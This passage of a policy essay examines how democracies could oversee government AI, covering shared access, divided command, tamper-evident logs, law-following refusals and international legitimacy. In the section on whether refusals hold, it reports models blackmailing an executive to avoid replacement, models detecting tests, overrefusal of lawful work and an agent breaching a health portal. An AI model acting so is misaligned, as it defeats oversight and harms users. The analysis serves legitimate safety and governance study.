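The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think schemes like Ackerman's won't work. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that only the executive has the information and speed that a crisis demands. Legislators and judges know this and don't want the blame if they block an action and people die, so they approve what the executive has already done or stretch an old statute to cover it. The 1976 Act supports their argument, since for decades Congress ignored its duty to consider every six months whether each emergency should end.

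They think politics still restrains presidents, who need public support, want to win elections, and have to persuade people that they are acting in good faith. For that reason, a president may invite opponents into his government or accept an outside inquiry.

*Youngstown* is awkward for this view, because Truman obeyed a court during a war. Posner and Vermeule can reply that he was very unpopular and the fighting was far away, so defying the justices would have hurt him more than it helped. But the law still mattered, because the companies knew from it where to bring their challenge and everyone else knew what would count as defiance. South Korea's constitution had the same effect in 2024. It requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it, so when 190 of the 300 members voted to end it, soldiers and officials knew that the president had to comply.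 Without that rule, they would have had to guess whether others would treat the vote as decisive.

AI could weaken the restraints that both sides of this argument rely on. A president with an obedient automated army could ignore a court more easily than Truman could. He could also more easily ignore public opinion, which Posner and Vermeule rely on to restrain him. If they are right that law does little to restrain a president, their alternative would also fail once he had such an army, which is a reason to keep any president from getting one.

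A legislature probably won't design good limits in the middle of a crisis. This is a reason to write them beforehand, when legislators don't yet know who will be president or which company will be in trouble.

### Which conditions come first

The table lists the conditions that each form of control needs. They are cumulative, so each row adds to those above it.

| Form of control | Conditions it adds |
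|---|---|
| Mandatory tests and audits | A statute that defines the power, written reasons from a named official, an appeal to a court, and protection for whistleblowers |
| Licensing and long halts | A regulator that neither promotes nor uses AI, and an end date or regular renewal |
| Control on secret grounds | Cleared reviewers with technical staff, and judges who read the evidence |
| Emergency takeover or a state-run project | Rising majorities for any emergency power, opposition members among the overseers, and statutory limits on what officials may do with the model |

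The statute comes first because the other conditions depend on it. Unless a statute defines officials' powers, a court can't tell whether they have exceeded them, and an inspector has no rules to check against. Reasons and appeals come next because they take little effort to provide and would have improved the June order without weakening it. Whistleblower protection is in the first row for the same reason, although it matters most when the work is secret.

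An agency that only tests models could begin inside the Commerce Department, as long as it published its methods and someone else decided what to do about the results. Once the agency can stop a release, it needs to be separate from the department, which could otherwise use that power to help a favoured company or punish a critic. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal is unnecessary for an ordinary licensing law, because Congress can amend it at any time. The requirement would also do harm, since a small minority could end safety testing by refusing to renew the law.

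A state-run project needs every condition in the table, because the president would control the model as well as the power to regulate it. Even those conditions may not be enough, because officials who control a transformative system might be able to refuse to obey a court ruling, whereas a licensing agency that loses a case can promptly comply.

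## Conditions on access to AI systems and on how they behave

Some limits have to work at the moment an official uses the system, because a court ruling does little good if officials already have what they wanted. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 27 days after President Trump announced them, which is fast for a court. In far less time, officials could use thousands of copies of a capable model to search the posts, travel records and phone locations of every journalist in the country and guess who their sources are.

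The law now restrains governments partly by threatening the people who work for them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this threat would not apply to AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. In the paper's example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner loses his eyesight. He can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under that law, the staff who withheld the medicine believed the note, and the state in this example is immune.

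The simplest limit would be to forbid governments from using AI agents at all. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a ban may sometimes be right but doubt it as a general rule. Citizens would miss out on better public services, and officials may need trusted AI to check private systems that people can't evaluate unaided. Competition from foreign governments might also make a ban hard to maintain.

Four other conditions would let a government use capable AI while limiting what the people in charge of it can do: shared access, divided command, records that officials can't secretly alter, and systems that refuse unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose remedies like these in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designs safeguards for an American government project to build AGI. She focuses mainly on accidents and misuse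 and excludes concentration of power, but several of her safeguards would also make it harder to seize power.

### Shared access

Shared access means that legislators, courts, auditors and opposition parties can use AI systems comparable to the executive's. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to share capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access to the best systems, and governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

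Suppose government lawyers use a new model to write a 3,000-page legal defence of a surveillance programme overnight. Committee staff without a similar model might need weeks to find the weak points, while staff with one could start questioning officials the next day.

Auditors don't need as much computing power as the executive if they can see a random sample of its work. Suppose a government's models produce 10 million documents a day, and auditors use their own model to check 10,000 of them. If 5,000 were improper files on citizens, the sample would contain about five, and the chance of missing them all would be less than 1%. If there were only 100 improper files, the auditors would have about a 10% chance of finding any that day. Sampling is therefore likely to catch mass surveillance but likely to miss a short operation against a few opponents.

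The executive should not run the AI system its overseers use, because it could read their questions or switch the system off. Congress could buy access directly from a developer and run the model on its own computers. It could also pass a law guaranteeing access for the minority party's committee staff, since a majority loyal to the president might otherwise cut them off.

### Divided command

Command of a model includes the power to change how it behaves, by retraining it or rewriting its standing instructions, and the power to direct many copies of it at once. When command is divided, nobody holds either power alone.

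In the United States, two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile from a silo, but the president alone can give the order. The two-person rule therefore protects against a rogue officer but not a rogue president. Davidson and his co-authors propose a stricter rule for military AI, under which no single person could direct enough systems to stage a coup. They would also have armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems would not affect all the others. For developers, they recommend security strong enough to keep even senior executives from secretly using a model without its safeguards.

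Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over the project. Staff would need the board's approval before training a large model at a new level of computing power or using one for certain kinds of research. One of her models is the safety board for American nuclear weapons plants, although that board can only advise. It has up to five members, with no more than three from the same party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them.

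She suggests simple majorities for decisions that are easy to reverse and supermajorities for those that are not. On a board of five, three members of the same party could form a simple majority by themselves. If a supermajority meant four votes, they would need at least one vote from outside their party.

Hastings-Woodhouse also makes it much easier to stop work than to start it. Any technical employee who feared an imminent disaster could halt a training run through one designated colleague, and a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. Congress could apply the same principle to government use of a finished model by letting one worried engineer suspend a suspicious task for an hour while an outside reviewer looked at it.

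However, she wants to confine the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave decisions about strategic uses to others. A model that accurately compiled files on journalists and stayed under human control could pass all the board's tests. To prevent that use, Congress would have to let the board or a separate body veto abuses of power as well. A veto would be safer than a power to give orders, which could make the board a rival ruler.

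Her project would also have a plan for responding to an internal coup, which might call for an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The plan could work against a group of scientists, but it would be much less useful against a president who commanded the military, or if the soldiers depended on the project's own systems.

### Records of government use

A useful record would show who gave each order, which versions of the model and its instructions were in use, and what the model produced. Records held only by the agency that uses the model are weak evidence, because its staff could delete embarrassing entries.

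A standard technique makes deletions from a log easy to detect. The computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the previous entry. Changing or deleting an old entry would change every hash after it. If the agency sends its latest hash to a court and to congressional auditors every hour, officials can't alter earlier entries without creating a mismatch with the outside copies. The hashes don't reveal what the entries contain, so the agency can share them even when the work is secret.

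This protects only entries that someone made. The FBI kept no record of its reasons for some of its searches, and a hash could not have revealed the omission. To prevent such gaps, the system would have to run only while writing to the record, and officials would have to be unable to run a copy elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that run only AI agents certified as law-following, and a law requiring the government to use such chips. A similar chip could require a working record. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the think tank RAND, which found controls of this general kind possible in principle but perhaps several years away.

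Someone independent also has to read the records. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a special inspector general with technical staff, like the ones Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. Congress should give its own auditors the same access, because a president can dismiss inspectors general.

She would also let employees dispute a decision before a panel from outside their chain of command, through a representative who keeps their names secret. The panel would have to try to resolve the dispute, whereas some existing channels only pass complaints upward. An engineer who noticed strange entries in the record could use this channel without first going public.

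### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They contrast these "law-following AIs" with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever doing so helped the person they work for and the risk of getting caught was low enough. In an article for Lawfare, they use Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example of a president who orders Navy commandos to assassinate a rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, even if the president were immune from prosecution, but an AI henchman would have no such restraint.

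This idea extends a familiar principle of employment and agency. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law of agency assumes people who act for others must still obey the law themselves. Otherwise an employer could profit from crimes by having someone else commit them.

Older proposals would have translated a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, since current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language. They propose testing whether an agent follows the law before the government uses it in a sensitive role, and barring agents that score too low. Courts could also cancel official directives that came from agents without these limits.

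Before a state can require AI agents to follow the law, legislators would have to say which duties apply to those agents. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, notes that the law places duties on persons, so AI agents currently have none. Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that courts can't simply apply that idea to a machine.

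Unclear law is the harder problem. An agent could interpret a statute itself, but it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it everywhere at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore improper influences on the court, so it could not treat an order as lawful because the judge was easy to bribe. This method works badly for the many rules on the executive that never come before a court.

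Presidents can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to refuse an order that rests on such an interpretation. If the agents had to accept every interpretation, a president could remove a legal limit by having a lawyer write a memo.

I think the best default for disputed orders depends on how much harm a delay would do. If a court has ruled on the question, the agent should follow the ruling. If no court has, and the action would be hard to undo, the agent should hold off, record the order and refer it to a judge. Waiting a day to search a journalist's records usually does little harm. There is no time to consult a judge when missiles are incoming, so legislators would have to settle the rules for air defence beforehand.

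### An order to compile files on journalists

Suppose a president's aide tells a government AI model to compile files on 2,000 journalists, including their movements, debts and likely sources. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. It makes an exception for authorized law enforcement, so the aide calls the project a leak investigation.

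| Stage | Who could see it | Who could stop it | What anyone could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aide asks engineers to remove the model's limits | The second official who must approve, and inspectors reading the record | The second official | Everything, by restoring the old instructions |
| The aide gives the order | Inspectors, and a judge if the model refers the order | The model, by refusing, or the judge | Everything, since no files exist yet |
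| The model compiles the files | Auditors who sample its work, and technical staff | Staff with the power to suspend a task, or a judge | Most of it, by deleting the files, unless someone has copied or read them |
| Officials use the files | Journalists, courts and opposition legislators, if they learn why the journalists became targets | Judges, and legislators who control the budget | Some of it, since a court can dismiss a charge but can't hide a source again |

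A leak investigation is a good pretext for surveillance because some leak investigations are genuine. A model might reasonably search the records of one official whom investigators suspect of leaking. It should treat a search of 2,000 journalists' records with no named suspect very differently, and a statute could require it to do so.

The early safeguards could all fail if the president had appointed both the second official and the inspectors, and the model accepted his lawyers' view of the Privacy Act. Auditors who worked for Congress would then be the first people likely to object. At the sampling rates above, they would have about an 86% chance of seeing at least one of the 2,000 files on the day the model wrote them. They would still need a judge or an engineer to stop the work, and by evening the aide might have read the files he cared about most.

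### Who should write the refusals

If companies decide what AI systems refuse to do, unelected managers limit what elected officials can do. Hegseth made this complaint against Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit has since held that training a model to refuse tasks can make its supplier a supply-chain risk. But refusals written by the executive branch don't constrain it, because an official who wants to break a rule can change it first.

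O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law has a better claim to govern how AI systems behave than any set of values a developer might choose. In a republic, elected representatives make the law, courts can strike it down, and established procedures settle disputes about its meaning. Congress could therefore list the orders that a government model must refuse and forbid officials to waive the list. A later Congress could remove an order from the list, but it would have to vote in public.

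A statute can't cover every case, so whoever turns it into training examples and tests will decide much of what it means in practice. A rule such as "Do not target people for their speech" leaves open whether a model may study the posts of someone who has threatened a judge. If only the developer's staff or the president's appointees answer such questions, the developer or the president will again control how the model behaves. Congress could give this work to a body with members from both parties, which would publish its examples and let outsiders challenge them in court. The body would need to keep some test questions secret so that developers couldn't train a model just to pass the tests.

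Courts would make the final decision in disputes, but that could give a single judge enormous power, because one mistaken ruling might change the behaviour of every government agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three judges, chosen at random from around the country, hear these cases first. Even so, judges would rule on far more of the government's daily work than they do now, and a president would have more reason to appoint loyal judges.

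Refusals required by a published statute seem better to me than either alternative, because citizens can see who wrote the limit and vote them out. But the legitimacy of these refusals depends on the law behind them. In a state where criticizing the ruling party is a crime, an AI system that follows the law would help the police find critics.

Law in a democracy can also lag behind what AI makes possible, as Anthropic argued about surveillance. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* raises the same problem for financial markets, where many AI agents could learn to get around rules meant to stop people from manipulating prices. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume the legal order will adapt by itself. If Anthropic was right that existing law allows combining commercial data on every American, a model that refused only unlawful orders would have obeyed an order to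 do so.

### Whether refusals hold under pressure

No government has publicly tried these four conditions together. There is more evidence against relying on refusals than against any other part of them. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, although those of some newer systems took far longer to break.

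Such tests mostly concern outsiders who try to trick a model. Officials who possess a model could also retrain it to stop refusing, so divided command is needed to protect its refusals.

Models also sometimes ignore instructions without anyone tricking them. In simulated office tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Instructions not to do so made the blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. The tests were contrived, but some of the situations in which a government would most need a model to refuse are contrived too. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can detect when they are being tested, so a good score before deployment may not predict how they behave afterwards.

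Even a small failure rate matters if an official can keep trying. Suppose each new wording of an unlawful order has an independent 1% chance of getting a model to comply. After 200 attempts, the official has about an 87% chance of success. If the system locks after three refusals and alerts an inspector, the chance is about 3%. Real attempts would not be independent, since a person learns from each refusal, but the example shows why a refusal should leave a record that someone else reads.

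Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. When a South Korean president ordered soldiers to remove legislators, commanders could reach different decisions. If a thousand drones ran the same model, an argument that worked on one might work on all of them. Using models from several developers would reduce this danger, but those models might share weaknesses if the developers used similar training methods.

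Models also refuse lawful requests, as Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If government staff made a million lawful requests a day and a model wrongly refused one in a thousand, it would make 1,000 mistakes a day. Staff would need a quick way to get these corrected, but a dishonest official could try to use it to get around a proper refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that testing every agent before deployment could also slow the government's adoption of AI.

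### The security objection

Security officials have a strong objection to shared access, because every new user is another possible route for a spy or a thief. If ten institutions stored a model and each had an independent 1% chance per year of losing it, the chance that at least one would lose it in a given year would be nearly 10%. Nobody can recall a stolen model. A legislator's aide with access could also misuse the model, for example to break into an opponent's email.

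One reply is that Congress, the courts and auditors could use a model without holding a copy. They could send their questions to one or two well-guarded data centres, as customers of AI companies already do, which would avoid most of the extra risk of theft. But a data centre's operator might read the questions or cut off the service, so the operator should not be an agency under the president's control. The overseers could also keep a slightly older model on their own computers as a backup.

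Overseers also don't need every AI ability the executive has. A judge checking a legal argument doesn't need a model that can design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Developers could remove or block those abilities in the versions they give to courts and opposition parties, and give the full version only to a few auditors with security clearance. This would leave overseers more vulnerable if the executive used its cyber abilities against them, so they would need their own cyber defenders and a model good enough to find intrusions.

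Limiting access also concentrates the risk of misuse among those who still have access, which is why the secret project was the worst choice in the earlier comparison of risks. The security objection is strongest against handing out copies of the most dangerous models. It is a weak reason for officials to withhold a hash of their records from a court, or to let one person change a model's instructions alone.

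## What a state owes to people outside its borders

A government can act with its citizens' full authority and still endanger billions of people who never voted for it. If Congress passed a good licensing law, and a careful agency then approved a training run with a small chance of causing a pandemic, Americans could say that people they had elected accepted the risk. The pandemic would also reach Nigeria, where nobody had elected those people. Nigeria's own AI laws would not stop a training run in Texas.

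Americans are about 4% of humanity. Philosophers disagree about whether everyone else should have a say in US decisions about transformative AI or only some protection from the results.

### A say for everyone the decision affects

According to the all-affected principle, people should be able to influence any collective decision that affects them. Fung and Gray (2024) note in *The All-Affected Principle* that many people like the principle because it is so simple.

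If everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, drawing up the list of voters is difficult, because who is affected depends on how the vote goes and which options are on the ballot. If Congress banned superintelligence, Nigerians would escape a danger and perhaps lose new medicines. If it rejected the ban or never voted, they would live with the danger. The political theorist Robert Goodin concludes in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* that in principle nearly everyone should have a vote on nearly everything.

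In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) adds that even an ideal democracy would limit what people may vote on, but not who may vote. Such a limit might stop a world electorate from handing power to an AI system that no later electorate could remove.

If everyone in the world had one vote on everything, foreigners could outvote Americans by about 23 to one on American school lunches. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss ways of weighting votes that could reduce this problem. One is to give people more votes the more a decision affects them. Another, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, is to give everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions. A Nigerian with 100 points could put 90 toward American AI policy and none toward school lunches.

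No institution could run such votes today, and many countries don't hold free elections. If the Chinese government cast 1.4 billion votes on behalf of its citizens, those citizens would still have no say. The principle is more useful for showing how many people a decision leaves out. A national superintelligence project would do very badly by that measure, because it might affect everyone alive while only one country's citizens could influence it.

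### A say for everyone the state coerces

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues from a narrower principle that a democracy must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, because coercion subjects one person to another's will. Since border guards coerce foreigners as well as citizens, he concludes that foreigners should take part in deciding how a state controls its borders.

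Abizadeh means that they must actually take part, on terms that treat them as free and equal. Having good reason to accept a policy isn't enough, since an enlightened autocrat's policies might pass that test. He argues that a people can't settle by vote who belongs to it, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. This is his reply to the objection that democracy means rule by a particular people, the citizens.

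A training run that might cause a pandemic doesn't coerce anyone abroad, because nobody threatens or forces them. On Abizadeh's principle, Nigerians therefore have no claim to a vote on the run itself. But if the finished system let the United States disarm other armies and give orders to other governments, Americans would owe a say to everyone who had to obey.

Abizadeh's critics would narrow the principle further. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that a state owes a democratic say only to people who are subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. This would probably exclude a tourist turned away at the airport, but it would not exclude people living under a foreign government that had used AI to gain permanent control of the world.

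### Protection without a vote

On a third view, each state answers to its own citizens but must respect the rights of people elsewhere. International law already works partly this way. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal made Canada pay compensation and ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. It also set rules for running the smelter, which protected the American farmers without giving them a vote in Canada.

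A duty to compensate can change what a state chooses. In the earlier race example, the state would not have approved the run if it had owed compensation for the 40 units of expected loss abroad. But the tribunal ruled after the damage, on clear evidence of who had caused it. After a worldwide disaster, there might be nobody able to pay or nobody left to be paid. A state would therefore have to pay before the run or accept outside limits on the risk.

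| Principle | Risk of an accident abroad | Use of AI to rule other countries | Refusal to let foreigners use a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-affected | Everyone at risk should have a say | Everyone should have a say | Those who lose or gain should have a say |
| All-coerced | No say because of the risk alone | Everyone ruled should have a say | A say only if the refusal is coercion |
| Each state for its own citizens, within limits | No vote, but a right to protection and perhaps compensation | The state must not do it | No vote, and usually no right to the model |

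All three principles count against a national project that would let one country rule the rest. They differ on a project whose builders would never use it to rule other countries but which might go badly wrong.

A state can also protect foreigners generously without giving them a democratic say. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, warn that people who judge AI governance only by its effects may overlook whether its procedures are legitimate. Foreigners who got free medicine from an American superintelligence could still object that nobody had asked them, just as citizens could if they learned of a secret project.

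In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) write that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone, and that who should have a say depends on why we value democracy. If we value it for protecting people's interests, a foreign inspector with real powers might be enough. But if we value it for treating people as equals, as Christiano does, an inspector is a poor substitute for a vote.

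Companies can't fill the gap by consulting the world themselves. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, argue that tech companies may improve accountability and transparency but lack the right kind of authority to make global governance democratic. OpenAI could survey users in 100 countries and learn a great deal, but it would choose the questions and could ignore the answers. The same would be true if the American government consulted foreigners as a courtesy.

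### The June order seen from abroad

The US government's order of 12 June 2026 to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 was a small example of a state deciding for everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Officials had given only verbal evidence that someone could get around the model's safeguards by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws.

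The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) infers that the department most likely relied on a 2018 export-control law, which lets officials privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about particular buyers of chips in China, but had never used one to deny access to every foreigner.

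A later letter supports this inference. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). American law treats giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country, so an export rule could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

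Four days earlier, on 26 June, the department had let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The German broadcaster DW described them as American firms and reported that Lutnick lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

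*Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an Australian report in Cyber Daily, quoted an expert who expected the order to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. In September a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The account also criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models, which was the company's own policy by then because the American controls had ended.

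The order kept German hospitals from using Fable 5 to find security flaws in their software, and the first defenders to regain access to Mythos 5 were American. But if the bypass was as dangerous as officials feared, the order also protected those hospitals from hackers. Under the all-affected principle, Germans should have had some influence over how to weigh these effects.

It is less clear whether the order coerced them. The British philosopher David Miller replies to Abizadeh that stopping someone from doing one thing is different from coercing them, because it leaves their other options open. The German hospital could still use other models, including Anthropic's older ones. Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States had a stronger complaint. They live under American law without a vote, and the order took away a tool they used for work because of their nationality.

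If each state answers to its own citizens, within limits, then the United States may usually refuse to export a product, and an 18-day interruption violated few foreigners' rights. Excluding foreigners from a transformative system for a long time would be much harder to defend. If the hospital needed an equally good AI to protect itself from AI attacks, officials who denied it that AI would leave its patients exposed.

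### Votes in a shared project

Outsiders would have more say if several governments built transformative AI together. Forethought thinks that the more seriously one takes the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a world government, the better a multilateral project looks. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

Suppose five governments have equal votes in a project, a simple majority decides, and each government has an independent 10% chance of becoming authoritarian over the next 20 years. The chance that at least three become authoritarian is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a project under one government. These figures are invented, and real governments may turn authoritarian together. The benefit also depends on the voting shares. If one member held 51% of the votes, the chance that an authoritarian government controlled the project would be at least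 10%.

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, shows how hard it is to choose each country's share of the votes. The United States and a group of mostly allied countries founded it in 1964 under a temporary agreement. Comsat, the American member, started with about 61% of the votes. New members could take at most 17% of the total, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%. Important decisions needed a total vote 12.5 percentage points larger than Comsat's share, so Comsat needed some partners, but no group of partners could overrule it.

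Comsat also managed the satellites, and European members complained that American companies won most of the contracts. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and tied each member's votes to its use of the system, with a cap of 40%.

Forethought proposes that an AGI project start under temporary rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after some years, because people will know more by then. It cites Intelsat as a precedent for this two-stage design. But the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat when other countries could still build their own satellites. A country with the only superintelligence might see no reason to give up anything.

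Votes based on use or investment also suit a phone network better than a dangerous technology. A poor country that made few international calls had little at stake in Intelsat, but it could have no votes in an AGI project and still bear the full risk of a disaster.

Forethought would instead give member countries fixed, weighted votes. If votes were proportional to population, a country could seize control by creating a billion digital citizens. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed weights avoid both problems, but Forethought admits they could become very unfair as populations changed.

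It would also admit only democracies. One reason is practical, since the United States would probably refuse to give so much power to the whole world. Another is that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going on to 8 billion adds only about two more. Counting this way makes it easy to overlook the people left out. If a coalition represented a billion people, seven billion would have no vote, and the growth in the number of voters would be little comfort to them.

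Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of military rule or government by a strong leader. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join. This is a reason for caution about a worldwide vote, but Christiano would not accept it as a reason to deny people an equal say, since the 31% who hold the same view in those countries keep their vote.

Voting shares mean little if one member can ignore them. If the data centre stood in Nevada, American soldiers could take it over whatever the board decided. Partners could protect themselves by keeping control of something the host needed. For example, a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. Control over the chip supply would give partners a good deal of leverage before the system existed, but probably less once the host had enough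 chips.

Forethought proposes compensating countries outside the project with major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. This might also discourage them from stealing the model or bombing the data centre. But outsiders with a guaranteed income from AI would get money without control, as Alaskans do with their oil payments, and unlike Alaskans, they could not vote for the government that might stop the payments.

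### A treaty against building it

A ban would avoid arguments about voting shares, because there would be no system to control. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor large clusters of chips. The limit on training runs is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders bill.

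A complete ban on superintelligence would treat countries more equally than most arms-control treaties. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and asked all others to go without them. Under a superintelligence ban, the United States and China would give up the same thing as Nigeria. The ban would also protect outsiders from both accidents and foreign rule.

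But a ban affects people abroad too. Someone dying of a disease that a superintelligence might have cured has an interest in the decision. A coalition that cut off chips to a country for refusing to sign a treaty would be coercing people who had no part in writing it. Without inspectors, a state can break a treaty in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. AI inspectors would have to keep up with methods that need fewer chips, though large data centres are easier to find than a laboratory that grows anthrax.

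### The US–China dialogue and the Manchester Compact

Governments have so far agreed to much less. In late September 2026, Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

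The planned US-China channel for AI incidents can carry only what the two governments know. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share.

The announced terms also leave out third countries. According to VOA, Australia says an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal there. Nothing in the terms would oblige the United States to contact Australia about a case like that. Two rivals may make everyone safer by avoiding a crisis, but they will naturally focus on dangers to each other.

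On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He hopes the G20, a group of large economies, will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and benefits for the public.

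Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for that summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report based on Politico's, said in early December that few people knew what form the compact would take. It would need American and Chinese approval. Burnham was expected to begin private talks rather than make any substantial move when he took over the presidency in Miami later that month.

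In non-binding principles endorsed in September, the G20 instead discouraged new AI regulators and asked governments to consider the cost of delaying new products. The United States proposed the principles, and according to Business Standard, China and Russia supported them. Britain could still build its compact around existing bodies such as its AI Security Institute, but the episode shows how much the most powerful member can shape what the group agrees. Nigeria has no seat of its own in the G20 and takes part only through the African Union.

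In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) distinguish how global governance comes about from what it should control and who should have a say. Great powers could negotiate a good compact among themselves and then present it to everyone else. Smaller countries might be wise to sign it, but they would have had little part in writing it.

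### One authority and no escape

International bodies have the faults of states and some of their own. If a treaty relied on the UN Security Council for enforcement, any of the five permanent members could veto action against itself. China's government would represent people who can't remove it, but excluding China would leave those people with no voice at all. Voters also have only indirect control over international decisions. A British voter who disliked how her country's delegate had voted on AI could respond only at the next general election, when the same vote would have to reflect her views on taxes and hospitals.

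A central authority could also leave dissidents with no safe place to go. Immanuel Kant, who wanted a league of free states, warned in 1795 that a single world monarchy would end in a "soulless despotism". A dissident can sometimes flee one country and criticise it from another. If one body controlled the only superintelligence, no other government would be strong enough to shelter that body's critics.

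Supporters of international control reply that national control leaves outsiders with no protection. A few countries can bargain with chips or market access, but the claim is nearly true for Nigeria. The worry that people could not escape a world body's rule also applies to a national project that succeeds. A country with the only superintelligence could rule everyone as completely as a world body could, and its leaders would answer to a much smaller share of the people they ruled. The worry is therefore a better argument for a ban, or for several projects that can restrain one another, than for leaving superintelligence to one nation.

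Several projects would bring back the danger of a race, and a ban may take years to negotiate, but a state could start warning and consulting outsiders sooner. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country that plans a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border must notify the countries at risk, share its assessment and let their public comment. It must consider the comments, but the other countries have no veto. Congress could require something similar before the riskiest training runs. Foreign evaluators with security clearance could read any parts of the assessment that were too dangerous to publish. Nigerians would still have no vote, but they would learn of the risk while there was still time to reduce it.
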